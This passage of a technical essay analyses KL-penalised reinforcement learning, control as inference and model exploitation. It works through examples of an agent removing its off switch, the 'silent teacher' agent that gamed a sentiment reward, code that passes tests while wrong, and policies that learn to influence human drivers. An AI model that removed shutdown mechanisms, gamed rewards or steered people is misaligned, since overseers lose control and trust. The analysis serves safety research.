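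Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains how direct preference optimisation uses this expression to train the policy on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence that the response was a success, and π\* is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, because raising J lowers the divergence from π\*.

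They use this reading to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, an outcome they call *distribution collapse*. The forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention was enough, but the model learned to repeat the word as often as possible. Korbak and colleagues would object to collapse even if the reward were perfect, because they want a language model to keep producing varied text.

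Readers of the forum version disagreed about this. One replied that a good decision-maker should usually settle on the best action, and that designers who want variety should reward it directly, so keeping the agent close to the old distribution looks like a hack. Another doubted that people will ever give reliable feedback on hard questions. If they don't, staying near existing data protects against optimising bad feedback. The disagreement depends largely on how good each reader expects the reward to become.

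A commenter also asked what happens when the model queries a search engine or talks with a person during training. The paper treats a response as one finished sequence and doesn't model state, but transcripts of these interactions include text the model didn't write. A respondent accepted the point and suggested treating the policy as a separate distribution for each state.

The two backups show what goes wrong otherwise. Someone who applied π₀ exp(r/β)/Z to whole transcripts would tilt the person's answers towards rewarding ones along with the model's own words, which is optimistic inference again. With the person's behaviour held fixed, the optimum in each state is

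π\*(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),

where Q uses the plain average over next states. A language model that acts through tools therefore needs the fixed-dynamics constraint as well as the penalty.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

Suppose π and π₀ act in the same environment and start from the same distribution of states. Their trajectory probabilities then differ only in the policy factors, and the rest cancel in the ratio:

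ln [p_π(τ) / p_π₀(τ)] = Σₜ ln [π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ)].

Now average both sides over trajectories drawn from π. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions. On the right, the average over actions in any given state is the KL divergence between the two policies there. Hence

KL(p_π(τ) ‖ p_π₀(τ)) = E_π[Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ))].

The proof requires π and the reference policy to share the same dynamics. If we predicted π's trajectories with optimistic transitions, the transition factors wouldn't cancel, and the state divergence would appear as an extra term.

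This total, K for short, also limits how far the agent can shift the state distribution at any later time t. One can split a trajectory into its state at time t and everything else, and the divergence splits the same way:

K = KL(states at time t) + E_π[KL(everything else, given that state)].

Neither part can be negative, so the divergence between the two state distributions is at most K. *Pinsker's inequality* turns this into a statement about ordinary probabilities. For any event E,

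|P_π(E) − P_π₀(E)| ≤ √(K/2).

If the reference policy leaves the meeting room locked on 5% of evenings, a robot that stays within 0.02 nats of that policy over a whole evening cannot raise that above 15%. This KL constraint does limit what an agent does to its environment, measured against what the reference policy would have done.

The limit is loose at the values of β that developers use. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. For an idealised, continuous version of this training that starts at the reference policy, they show that K never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial pass rate. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common β in this kind of training and treats β = 1 as a severe stress test. For a model that initially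 passes 20% of the time, the limit on K is 0.8 nats at β = 1 but 20 nats at β = 0.04, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound when K is above 2 nats.

### What a few nats can buy

A more exact calculation gives the price of making an event likelier. If the event has probability ε under the reference policy, raising it to q takes at least

q ln(q/ε) + (1−q) ln[(1−q)/(1−ε)]

nats. When the event depends only on the agent's own choices, the agent needs no more than that. Certainty costs ln(1/ε).

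| Probability under the reference policy | Price of 10% | Price of 50% | Price of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 0.14 | 1.61 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.8 |

Thirteen or fourteen nats is not much for a long piece of text. A policy that diverges by an average of 0.01 nats per token diverges by 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which could make certain two separate actions that each had a 1% chance under the reference policy.

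Nats also measure improbability rather than harm, which is a weakness of KL control too. Rewriting an essay in another style might take hundreds of nats and affect nobody, while a software agent's decision to delete a database may take only a few.

The shutdown example shows that the penalty makes an agent about as safe as its reference policy, less whatever departures the penalty still allows. Removing the off switch was worth 2.49 more to that agent than leaving it alone. If the reference policy removes the switch one time in a hundred, the trained agent removes it 11% of the time when β is 1, half the time when β is about 0.54, and practically always when β is 0.04. If the reference policy never removes the switch, the divergence for doing so is infinite, and the trained agent leaves the switch alone at any β above zero.

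A KL penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Moya and colleagues call a response an "accepted error" if it passes the check but is wrong, like code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Staying close to π₀ limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but that probability may still rise. They also prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. The same training record could arise in two situations, where the accepted responses that are correct in one are wrong in the other, and vice versa. Training would make the same update in both, so an update that removes errors in one would remove correct responses in the other. The proof covers a KL penalty because the penalty uses only the two policies. Moya and colleagues propose audits that reveal whether some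 of the accepted responses are correct.

A reference policy can also vary its actions too little. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested reference policies with the same average behaviour but less and less variation around it. As the variation shrank, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning became unstable or stopped. This failure is at least easy to notice during training.

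### When the reference policy is a prediction of people

The ideal reference policy would be a trusted person, but developers only have a model that predicts what people write or do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this substitution undermines the penalty. (Cohen and Hutter also worked on the sealed-room design.)

KL divergence doesn't behave like distance, so an agent can stay close to a predictor of a trusted person without staying close to the person. Suppose the person never takes some action, and the predictor gives it a 1% chance but otherwise matches the person. The person's divergence from the predictor is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

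The main theorem concerns new situations, where a careful predictor has to hedge. It uses an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. The proof goes roughly like this.

1. Take any hypothesis about how people act. It has a twin that makes identical predictions until some event E happens, and from then on predicts that they will pursue the agent's reward almost optimally.
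2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. It has to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy, plus a number that sets how good the policy must be.
3. As long as E has never happened, both hypotheses fit all the data equally well. No quantity of data about people can lower the twin's weight relative to the original.
4. The predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about 2^(−Δ) or more once E happens, and the agent can switch to it for roughly Δ bits.

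If Δ were 20 bits, the penalty for the switch would be about 14 nats, the same as for the one-in-a-million event in the table. The penalty applies only once, because the predictor soon assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing. Its size doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting afterwards, or on how the people in the data behaved.

More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

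They don't blame the choice of KL divergence. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If designers limited that instead, the agent would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference policy were perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

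### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens in a real language model by training an agent to play a teacher in a chat with a student. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. After each reply from the student, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

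The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as in ordinary RLHF, but had trouble tuning it. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped the agent from learning anything. So they built a policy network that can't exceed a total KL budget for the episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

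With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more. The agent also switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit in the episode, and this switch used budget only once. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force silence throughout the episode, but it used nearly its whole budget moving toward silence.

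GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained model the better teacher 89% of the time against the 20-nat agents and 85% against the 10-nat ones. Longer chats did not dilute the effect, even though the same budget had to cover more tokens. Empty responses were about as frequent in longer episodes as in shorter ones with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, because more of the chat came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

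They also estimate how far the agent's behaviour had moved from that of real people. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real people while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

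The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, redirect a predictor into a simple pattern that people rarely show. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are usually simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and a silent teacher isn't seeking influence over anything. The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can build. A developer could reasonably take the experiment and the theorem together as a reason not to rely on the penalty for a much more capable agent, but they don't show that the agents of 2025 were already escaping it in this way.

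### A reference policy that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the trusted person assigns to it, instead of averaging over the hypotheses. Suppose one plausible hypothesis is that a caretaker locks the room 30% of the time and otherwise leaves it open, and another is that the caretaker always leaves it open. The pessimistic predictor gives locking the room a probability of 0 and leaving it open a probability of 0.7. With the remaining probability of 0.3, the agent asks a person what to do.

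If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent then diverges from the predictor at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting its divergence from the predictor also limits its divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda showed that the requests for help become rare over time.

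Nobody knows how to compute this predictor efficiently, and nobody has tested it in an experiment. In a forum discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't do themselves. The reader added that a person might happily reward a cure for malaria even if it came from steps that person would not have taken. The paper concedes much of this and says it offers a route to decent superhuman performance that avoids catastrophe, but not to the best possible performance.

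A later proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), uses no reference policy. Its Bayesian agent believes that a very large negative reward is possible, although the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. If the agent has been doing well, it avoids novel schemes because they might lead to the large loss. The method relies on the agent averaging over outcomes in the ordinary way, since an optimistic agent would barely react to the possible loss.

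### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all current cutting-edge language models were KL-regularised to a predictive base model. Many published recipes for reasoning models no longer fit that description.

The change came with training on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The dominant algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original version also penalises KL divergence from a reference model. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped this penalty. It argues that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. DAPO also replaced the learned reward model with a check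 of the final answer, which leaves fewer reward errors for the model to exploit. A model trained with DAPO scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO on the same base model, but the paper's tests don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

*Olmo 3* (December 2025), the report on a family of open models, described omitting the penalty as common practice and found that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also omitted it, by setting β to zero.

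Other developers kept the KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists Kimi's training method and REINFORCE++ among those that use one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but corrects how it estimates the divergence. It reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without its KL term when rewards were sparse, but that term kept the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to a trusted policy.

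*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason for keeping some penalty even when the checker is reliable. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0, many policies achieve a perfect score, and reward alone doesn't favour any of them. With a small β, π\* approaches the base model conditioned on being correct, which preserves the variety of the base model's correct answers.

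Recipes without the penalty usually still limit each update. DAPO stops reinforcing a token within a round of training once its probability reaches 1.28 times what it was at the start of the round. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* had predicted that such a limit could replace the penalty, because it controls how quickly the policy changes. But the limit doesn't control how far the policy eventually moves. At DAPO's setting, a token with a probability of 1% could become almost certain in about 19 rounds.

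## When the model is learned or the environment responds to the agent

The fixed-dynamics constraint ties an agent's predictions to its model, so the predictions are only as realistic as the model. Agents often have to learn their models from data, and people may behave differently after meeting an agent.

### Exploiting a learned model

In *model-based* reinforcement learning, a program fits a transition model to recorded experience and then trains a policy on runs generated by the model. *RENEW* (2026) describes the main weakness of this approach, *model exploitation*. The policy learns to exploit errors in the model's transitions, which lead to high returns in the generated runs but not in the real environment.

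Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network's imitation of it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agent learned to move in a way that put out fireballs as they formed. No movement does this in the real game. The plan's state divergence was still zero, because the agent's predictions matched its model's exactly.

This can happen even if the model's errors don't favour the agent on average. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model misjudges the value of each by a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan that looks best will look 1.54 better than it is. With a thousand plans, the gap is 3.24. Searching more plans therefore makes the agent overestimate its chosen plan by more, even though it averages over next states exactly as the fixed-dynamics backup requires.

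*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the earlier risky-action example, the model that overrates the gamble ranks it above the safe action, while the real dynamics rank it below, so the two are exploitable.

The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies, such as one that contains every small variation on some policy. Unless a policy's values under the two models rise and fall together, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The exceptions are models that rank all policies identically and models under which every policy is equally good. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which the two models can't disagree by more than a chosen margin. Exploitability in this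 sense doesn't always lead to a bad choice, because the policy the agent picks might not be in a pair that the models rank in opposite orders.

Some agents seem to avoid the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task, with three training seeds and ten test episodes per seed, and found only small differences. It suggests the differences are small because the agent plans over a short enough horizon and corrects mistakes by replanning at every step. The comparison covered only one task, and the models for other tasks may be less accurate.

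Exploitation can also help engineers find a model's weak points. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained robot policies entirely inside a learned model. When a policy exploited one of the model's errors, they ran the policy on the real robot and retrained the model on the results. For a humanoid that had to lift a box by its handle, seven rounds of this produced 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data.

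### Optimistic and pessimistic models

Optimism can also return if one trains the model and the policy together to earn reward, since the model can then learn to predict rewarding transitions. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, allow this but make the agent pay for it. They replace the reward r at each step with

(1 − γ) ln r + ln [p(s'|s,a) / q(s'|s,a)] − (1 − γ) ln(1 − γ),

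where p is the true transition rule, q is the learned one and rewards must be positive. Averaged over q's predictions, the middle term is minus the state divergence. The objective therefore includes the term that the fixed-dynamics constraint sets to zero.

Suppose a push has an equal chance of opening the door, which earns 3, or failing to, which earns 1. The true average reward is 2. The best model under this objective weights each outcome by its reward, so it predicts a 75% chance of opening. The average reward under that prediction is 2.5, which is too high. But the average logarithm of the reward under the same prediction is 0.824, and subtracting the state divergence of 0.131 nats leaves ln 2 (about 0.693), the logarithm of the true average.

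This works because of the logarithm. The free-dynamics backup computes ln E[exp V]. If V is ln R, where R is the return, the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves ln E[R], which ranks actions by their true average return. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that their objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, although it can be lower in longer tasks. An earlier method without the logarithm can select a policy with a slightly lower average return if its returns vary much more.

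Since the true transition probabilities are unknown, they train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones and use its output to estimate the middle term. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is as accurate as possible. In their simulations, the optimistic model could help the agent explore. An agent can therefore avoid the bad effects of wishful thinking even when the state divergence isn't zero, if its objective penalises the divergence correctly.

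Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, bias the predictions in the other direction. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its plans, so it keeps a belief about which transition rules are plausible. At each step of a plan, it draws N candidate rules from that belief and uses the k-th worst. Suppose the agent thinks a push has either a 90% or a 10% chance of opening the door, and considers both equally likely. Its average prediction is 50%. If it draws two candidates and uses the worse one, its average prediction falls to 30%. On standard benchmarks, the method clearly beat the previous best results in 9 of 18 combinations of environment and dataset and was competitive in the rest.

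Pessimism makes an agent less likely to rely on errors that make a plan look better than it is, but it can give the agent more reason to seek influence. In the shutdown example, suppose the agent doesn't know whether its chance of being switched off is 5% or 15% per step. The average is 10%, so leaving the switch alone is still worth 6.51. If the agent instead draws two of these chances at every step and plans with the higher one, the average rises to 12.5% and the value of leaving the switch alone falls to 5.90. Removing the switch is still worth 9, so the agent removes it 96% of the time instead of 92%.

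### When deployment changes the dynamics

The agent can make even an accurate model wrong. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments where the transition rule and the rewards depend on the deployed policy. For example, a self-driving car may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the environment that its own deployment produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other policy would earn more when each is judged in the environment it produces. The usual approach is repeated retraining, in which engineers deploy a policy, measure how the environment now behaves, and train the next policy as if that behaviour were fixed.

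Suppose a company's cars often meet another driver at a narrow junction. A car gets a reward of −2.5 if it waits. If it edges forward, it gets 0 if the other driver gives way and −6 if not. Before the company deploys its cars, drivers give way half the time. After deployment, drivers learn what to expect, and they give way with probability 0.5 + 0.4x if the cars edge forward with probability x. In each round of training, engineers first refit the prior dynamics to the drivers' latest behaviour, then train the policy with the fixed-dynamics constraint and the usual entropy bonus.

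| Round | Drivers give way, in the refitted model | Cars edge forward | Drivers give way after deployment | State divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 65% | 0 |
| 2 | 65% | 60% | 74% | 0 |
| 3 | 74% | 72% | 79% | 0 |
| 4 | 79% | 77% | 81% | 0 |
| Eventually | 82% | 81% | 82% | 0 |

The state divergence is zero in every round because it compares the agent's predictions with a model that engineers have just refitted. The constraint therefore can't detect that the drivers have changed a good deal. The final predictions diverge from the drivers' original behaviour by 0.23 nats per encounter.

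Each of these training rounds treated drivers' current chance of giving way as fixed, so the cars had no incentive to change the drivers' behavior. The drift is therefore an auto-induced distributional shift, not influence-seeking. A performatively optimal policy, by contrast, accounts for how drivers will adapt. With the same entropy bonus, it edges forward 99% of the time, after which drivers give way 89% of the time. It earns an average of −0.66 per encounter, compared with −1.34 for the stable policy, because its optimization includes the benefit of teaching drivers to yield.

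Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, treat settling for a stable policy as a shortcoming of earlier work. They give the first method that provably finds an optimal policy in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation, under certain conditions on how strongly the environment responds. The method estimates how to improve a policy by comparing the returns of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. This is better for maximizing reward, but it also gives the agent a motive to influence people, which ordinary retraining does not.

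Retraining doesn't always converge, and the policy it converges to can depend on the starting policy. If all the rewards at the junction were ten times larger, the cars would begin by waiting more than 99% of the time, and later rounds would hardly change this. But if they had started by always edging forward, they would keep doing so. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if a smoothing term in the objective, which plays a similar role to the entropy bonus, is strong enough relative to how strongly the environment responds. *Performative Prediction* (2020) had earlier proved convergence under a similar condition for programs that make predictions, and showed that retraining can fail to converge when the condition isn't met.

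Drivers might also take months to adapt. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous condition as well as on the latest policy. As with the oiled hinge, if the state includes the drivers' habits, the transition rule stays fixed and the agent can change those habits through ordinary actions. If its objective includes later encounters, the agent then has a reason to do so, even without a special method for performative environments.

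### Environments that respond to the policy itself

An environment can also respond to what an agent is likely to do before the agent does it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, describes a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving looks better. But once drivers know that such cars are always careful, they may start cutting them off, a kind of bullying that people have already reported.

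The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains a smaller prize. Someone who can predict the agent's policy has already decided whether to fill the opaque box. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the opaque box contains 10 with the same probability that the policy gives to taking it alone, and the transparent box always contains 5. For any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking the opaque box alone. But an agent that always takes the opaque box alone earns 10, while one that always takes both earns 5.

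They study agents that learn a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest value. They prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available given that policy. Ratifiability is essentially the same condition as performative stability. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which gives the agent a reward of 5. In some environments, the agent can't settle on a policy. Suppose it is trying to avoid Death, who will go to whichever of two cities the agent is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and an agent that always favours one action can never reach it.

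The fixed-dynamics constraint doesn't determine whether an agent takes one box or both. If the agent's model contains only p(s'|s,a), the agent treats the contents of the box as given and takes both. A modeller could instead add the policy as an input, p(s'|s,a,π). The agent could then choose its policy for the effect on the predictor, even though the agent's predictions would match the model for every policy and the state divergence would be zero.

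### Choosing the transition rule

In a configurable decision process, the transition rule is chosen along with the policy. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* looks for the pair of available rule and policy with the highest expected reward. A driver, for example, can choose the car's tyres as well as how to steer. A supervisor may also choose the rule, as when a supermarket manager rearranges the shelves to suit customers. Unlike in optimistic inference, the environment actually follows the chosen rule.

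The paper's analysis separates the two ways of changing an environment. Let D(π) be the average difference between the old and new policies, adding up the changes in all the action probabilities, and let D(P) be the corresponding difference between transition rules. The total change in the discounted state distribution is at most

γ/(1 − γ) × [D(π) + D(P)].

Holding the rule fixed sets D(P) to zero but leaves the other term. With γ = 0.9, moving one percentage point of probability from one action to another in every state could change where the agent spends up to 9% of its discounted time.

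In one version of Lu and colleagues' model-changing actions, an action's cost grows exponentially with the size of the change, and a budget caps the total cost. This limits how much an agent alters its environment, but the limit comes from the cost and the budget, as it does in KL control.

### Making predictions come true

In active inference, an agent's preferences take the form of predictions. The agent has a model that gives high probability to the states it prefers, and it acts to bring those states about. Christiano distinguishes two procedures that people might describe as "minimising prediction error".

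An agent can turn its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjust its other beliefs to fit them, including its beliefs about what it will do, and then act accordingly. Christiano considers this an implementation detail, since it is equivalent to forming beliefs separately and acting to get what one wants. Control as inference works this way, but the equivalence depends on not letting this optimism affect the agent's beliefs about chance, which the fixed-dynamics constraint prevents.

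The other procedure is to plan ahead so that future observations are easier to predict. An agent might do this by reading a textbook or locking itself in a dark room. Christiano thinks Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference, has this procedure in mind, but doubts that it describes people well. Evidence that people act on optimistic beliefs doesn't show that they plan to make the world predictable.

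Planning for predictability gives an agent a motive to control its environment even if it has no task. A 10% chance of shutdown leaves 0.33 nats of uncertainty at each step, which the agent could eliminate by removing the switch. It could also do so by switching itself off, a passive solution similar to that of Rhinehart and colleagues' agent, which hid in an empty room.

### Which type of inference is active inference?

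Two recent papers compare active inference with control as inference. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) follows Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues in describing each method by the entropy terms it adds to ordinary inference. Nuijten and colleagues revised those terms for active inference in 2026. All the methods minimise their objective, so an entropy term with a plus sign is a penalty and one with a minus sign is a bonus.

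| Method | Entropy terms added to ordinary inference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inference with free dynamics | None |
| Planning | + actions, given the state |
| Active inference, 2025 version | − next states, given the state and action; + observations, given the state and the model's unknown parameters |
| Active inference planning, 2026 version | + actions, given the state; − next states, given the state and action; + twice the observations, given the state and parameters; − observations, given the state alone |

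Control as inference has no counterpart to the observation terms, which give the agent a reason to seek clear observations and to learn about the parameters, such as where the pits are on a map. It also lacks the bonus for unpredictable next states.

The 2025 version has no planning term. Nuijten and colleagues argue that an active inference agent needs one, because otherwise its beliefs can settle on favourable states that its policy can't produce. They describe planning with this term as maximising expected reward, but that is only true if the dynamics are also fixed, because the term only removes the bonus for random actions.

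They tested the methods in three small grid worlds. In one, a robot could check whether rocks were good before collecting them. With the full method, it collected 98.7% of the good rocks and earned 4.01 on average, while with every other method it went straight to the exit for a reward of 1. In another, where the agent had to find gold among hidden hazards, the success rate rose from 1.2% with ordinary inference to 5.5% with the planning term and 40.7% with the full method. The observation terms therefore mattered much more than the planning term in these tasks. They gave the agent a reason to act, but mainly to gather information, for example by checking a rock, which doesn't change the rock.

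### A target distribution for the world

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, give perception and action a single objective. The agent minimises

KL(actual(x, z) ‖ target(x, z)),

where x stands for everything it senses and z for its internal variables, such as beliefs. Perception changes the beliefs to fit the inputs, while action changes the inputs to fit the target. Optimistic predictions can't reduce the divergence by themselves, because the inputs in the actual distribution are those the agent really receives.

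Control as inference also minimises a divergence from a target, but its target is the environment's dynamics multiplied by exp(reward). When the dynamics are fixed, the transition probabilities cancel, so the objective neither rewards nor penalises randomness in the environment. If the target leaves out the dynamics, these probabilities don't cancel, and the randomness affects the objective.

Suppose the target is for a door to be open 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of ln 0.8 when open and ln 0.2 when closed. A robot can either hold the door open or let a draught move it, which keeps it open 80% of the time.

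| | Hold the door open | Leave it to the draught |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| Divergence from the target | 0.22 | 0 |

Control as inference favours holding the door open, while divergence minimisation favours leaving it alone. If the draught kept the door open only 20% of the time, leaving it would have a divergence of 0.83, and a divergence-minimising robot would do better to hold it open. Such an agent intervenes when the world is far enough from its target, so how much influence it seeks depends on its target.

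In a conceptual paper without experiments, Hafner and colleagues recommend flexible world models as targets. With such a target, minimising the divergence also increases the information that the agent's internal variables carry about its inputs. The information that actions carry about future inputs is called empowerment, and they describe agents that choose actions to "maximally influence future inputs". An agent could pursue this objective even with perfectly accurate predictions and an unchanging transition rule, because part of the objective rewards influence.

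## Experiments in small simulated environments

Researchers have tested prediction and influence separately, in environments small enough for them to work out the best behaviour and compare the agents' behaviour with it. Some experiments put agents in highly random environments and check whether they stop counting on lucky outcomes once the dynamics are fixed. Others let agents benefit from changing their surroundings and check whether they do. The fixed-dynamics constraint, or something equivalent, explains most of the improvement in the experiments on luck. It can't explain the results on influence, because none of those agents used optimistic inference.

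### A cliff in the wind

In *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) built a maze that makes the optimism easy to see. The reward is −1 for each step, −5 for traps along a cliff and 0 for the goal. Reaching a trap or the goal sends the agent back to the start. Wind on six squares pushes the agent left 35% of the time and down 35% of the time, and otherwise has no effect.

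The experiments used rewards multiplied by 50 before exponentiation, so an agent could assume good luck with little effect on its objective. Each nat of state divergence lowered the objective by only 0.02 units of reward. Predicting with certainty that the wind wouldn't blow on a given square added 1.2 nats, which lowered the objective by 0.024 units, while a trap lowered it by 5. The agent that used free-dynamics inference therefore failed to predict how often it would fall off the cliff. The corrected agent predicted its falls realistically and followed the optimal policy.

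The correction itself is unusual. Instead of forbidding the predicted dynamics to move, Arriojas and colleagues leave the inference free and give it a model that is too pessimistic by exactly the right amount:

p_b(s'|s,a) ∝ p(s'|s,a) exp(−βV(s')),

where β is the multiplier on the rewards. They also add KL(p‖p_b)/β to the reward for each action. Take the earlier gamble, which gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. With β = 1, the pessimistic model puts the chance of the good outcome at about five in a million, and the added reward is 0.89. Optimistic inference then raises the five in a million back to 10%, and the value of the gamble comes out at −9, as it does with fixed dynamics.

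In a maze, the procedure alternates between updating V and updating the pessimistic model, since each depends on the other, until the predicted dynamics match the true ones. On the windy cliff, it also worked for an agent that learned only from records of random moves. The first round produced the optimistic policy, and further rounds improved it to the optimal one. In another test, the researchers disabled the action "up", and the method found a route that used the wind to carry the agent where it could no longer walk.

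These experiments all used tables of states, and nobody has proved that the alternation always converges. But the comparison is well controlled, because both agents have the same maze and rewards and differ only in how they treat chance.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Optimistic inference came back in the early 2020s through methods that weren't designed to use it. The best known, Decision Transformer, trains a network on recorded episodes to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To get good behaviour, one then gives the network the current situation and a high total, and it predicts the action that usually comes before such a total.

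*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how imitating episodes selected by their return can fail, using a gambling task with three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, but one of them, which averages −2.5, pays 1 half the time. If the recorded player chose actions at random, two-thirds of the episodes that paid 1 came from the safe action and one-third from this gamble. A policy that imitates those episodes therefore gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. More data can't help, because the proportions are already correct and the policy still imitates none of the episodes in which the gamble lost.

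Their main theorem states when asking for a result works. With unlimited data, a policy trained this way reliably achieves a goal if and only if

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, goal achieved).

The history here includes the latest action. This test applies the fixed-dynamics constraint to the goals one may ask for. In the gambling task, "an average reward of 1" passes, but "a total reward of 1" fails because knowing that the player received 1 also tells you that the gamble paid off.

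Paster and colleagues turned this into a method called ESPER. One network sorts recorded episodes into clusters, and a second is trained to predict the next state using the cluster labels. The first is trained to make the labels useless for that prediction, so episodes that differ only in luck should end up in the same cluster. ESPER then trains the policy on the average reward of each episode's cluster instead of the episode's actual total. The table gives each method's best average score over three training runs, out of a possible 1. Conservative Q-learning is an established method that learns cautious estimates of each action's value.

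| Task | Conditioning on total reward | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
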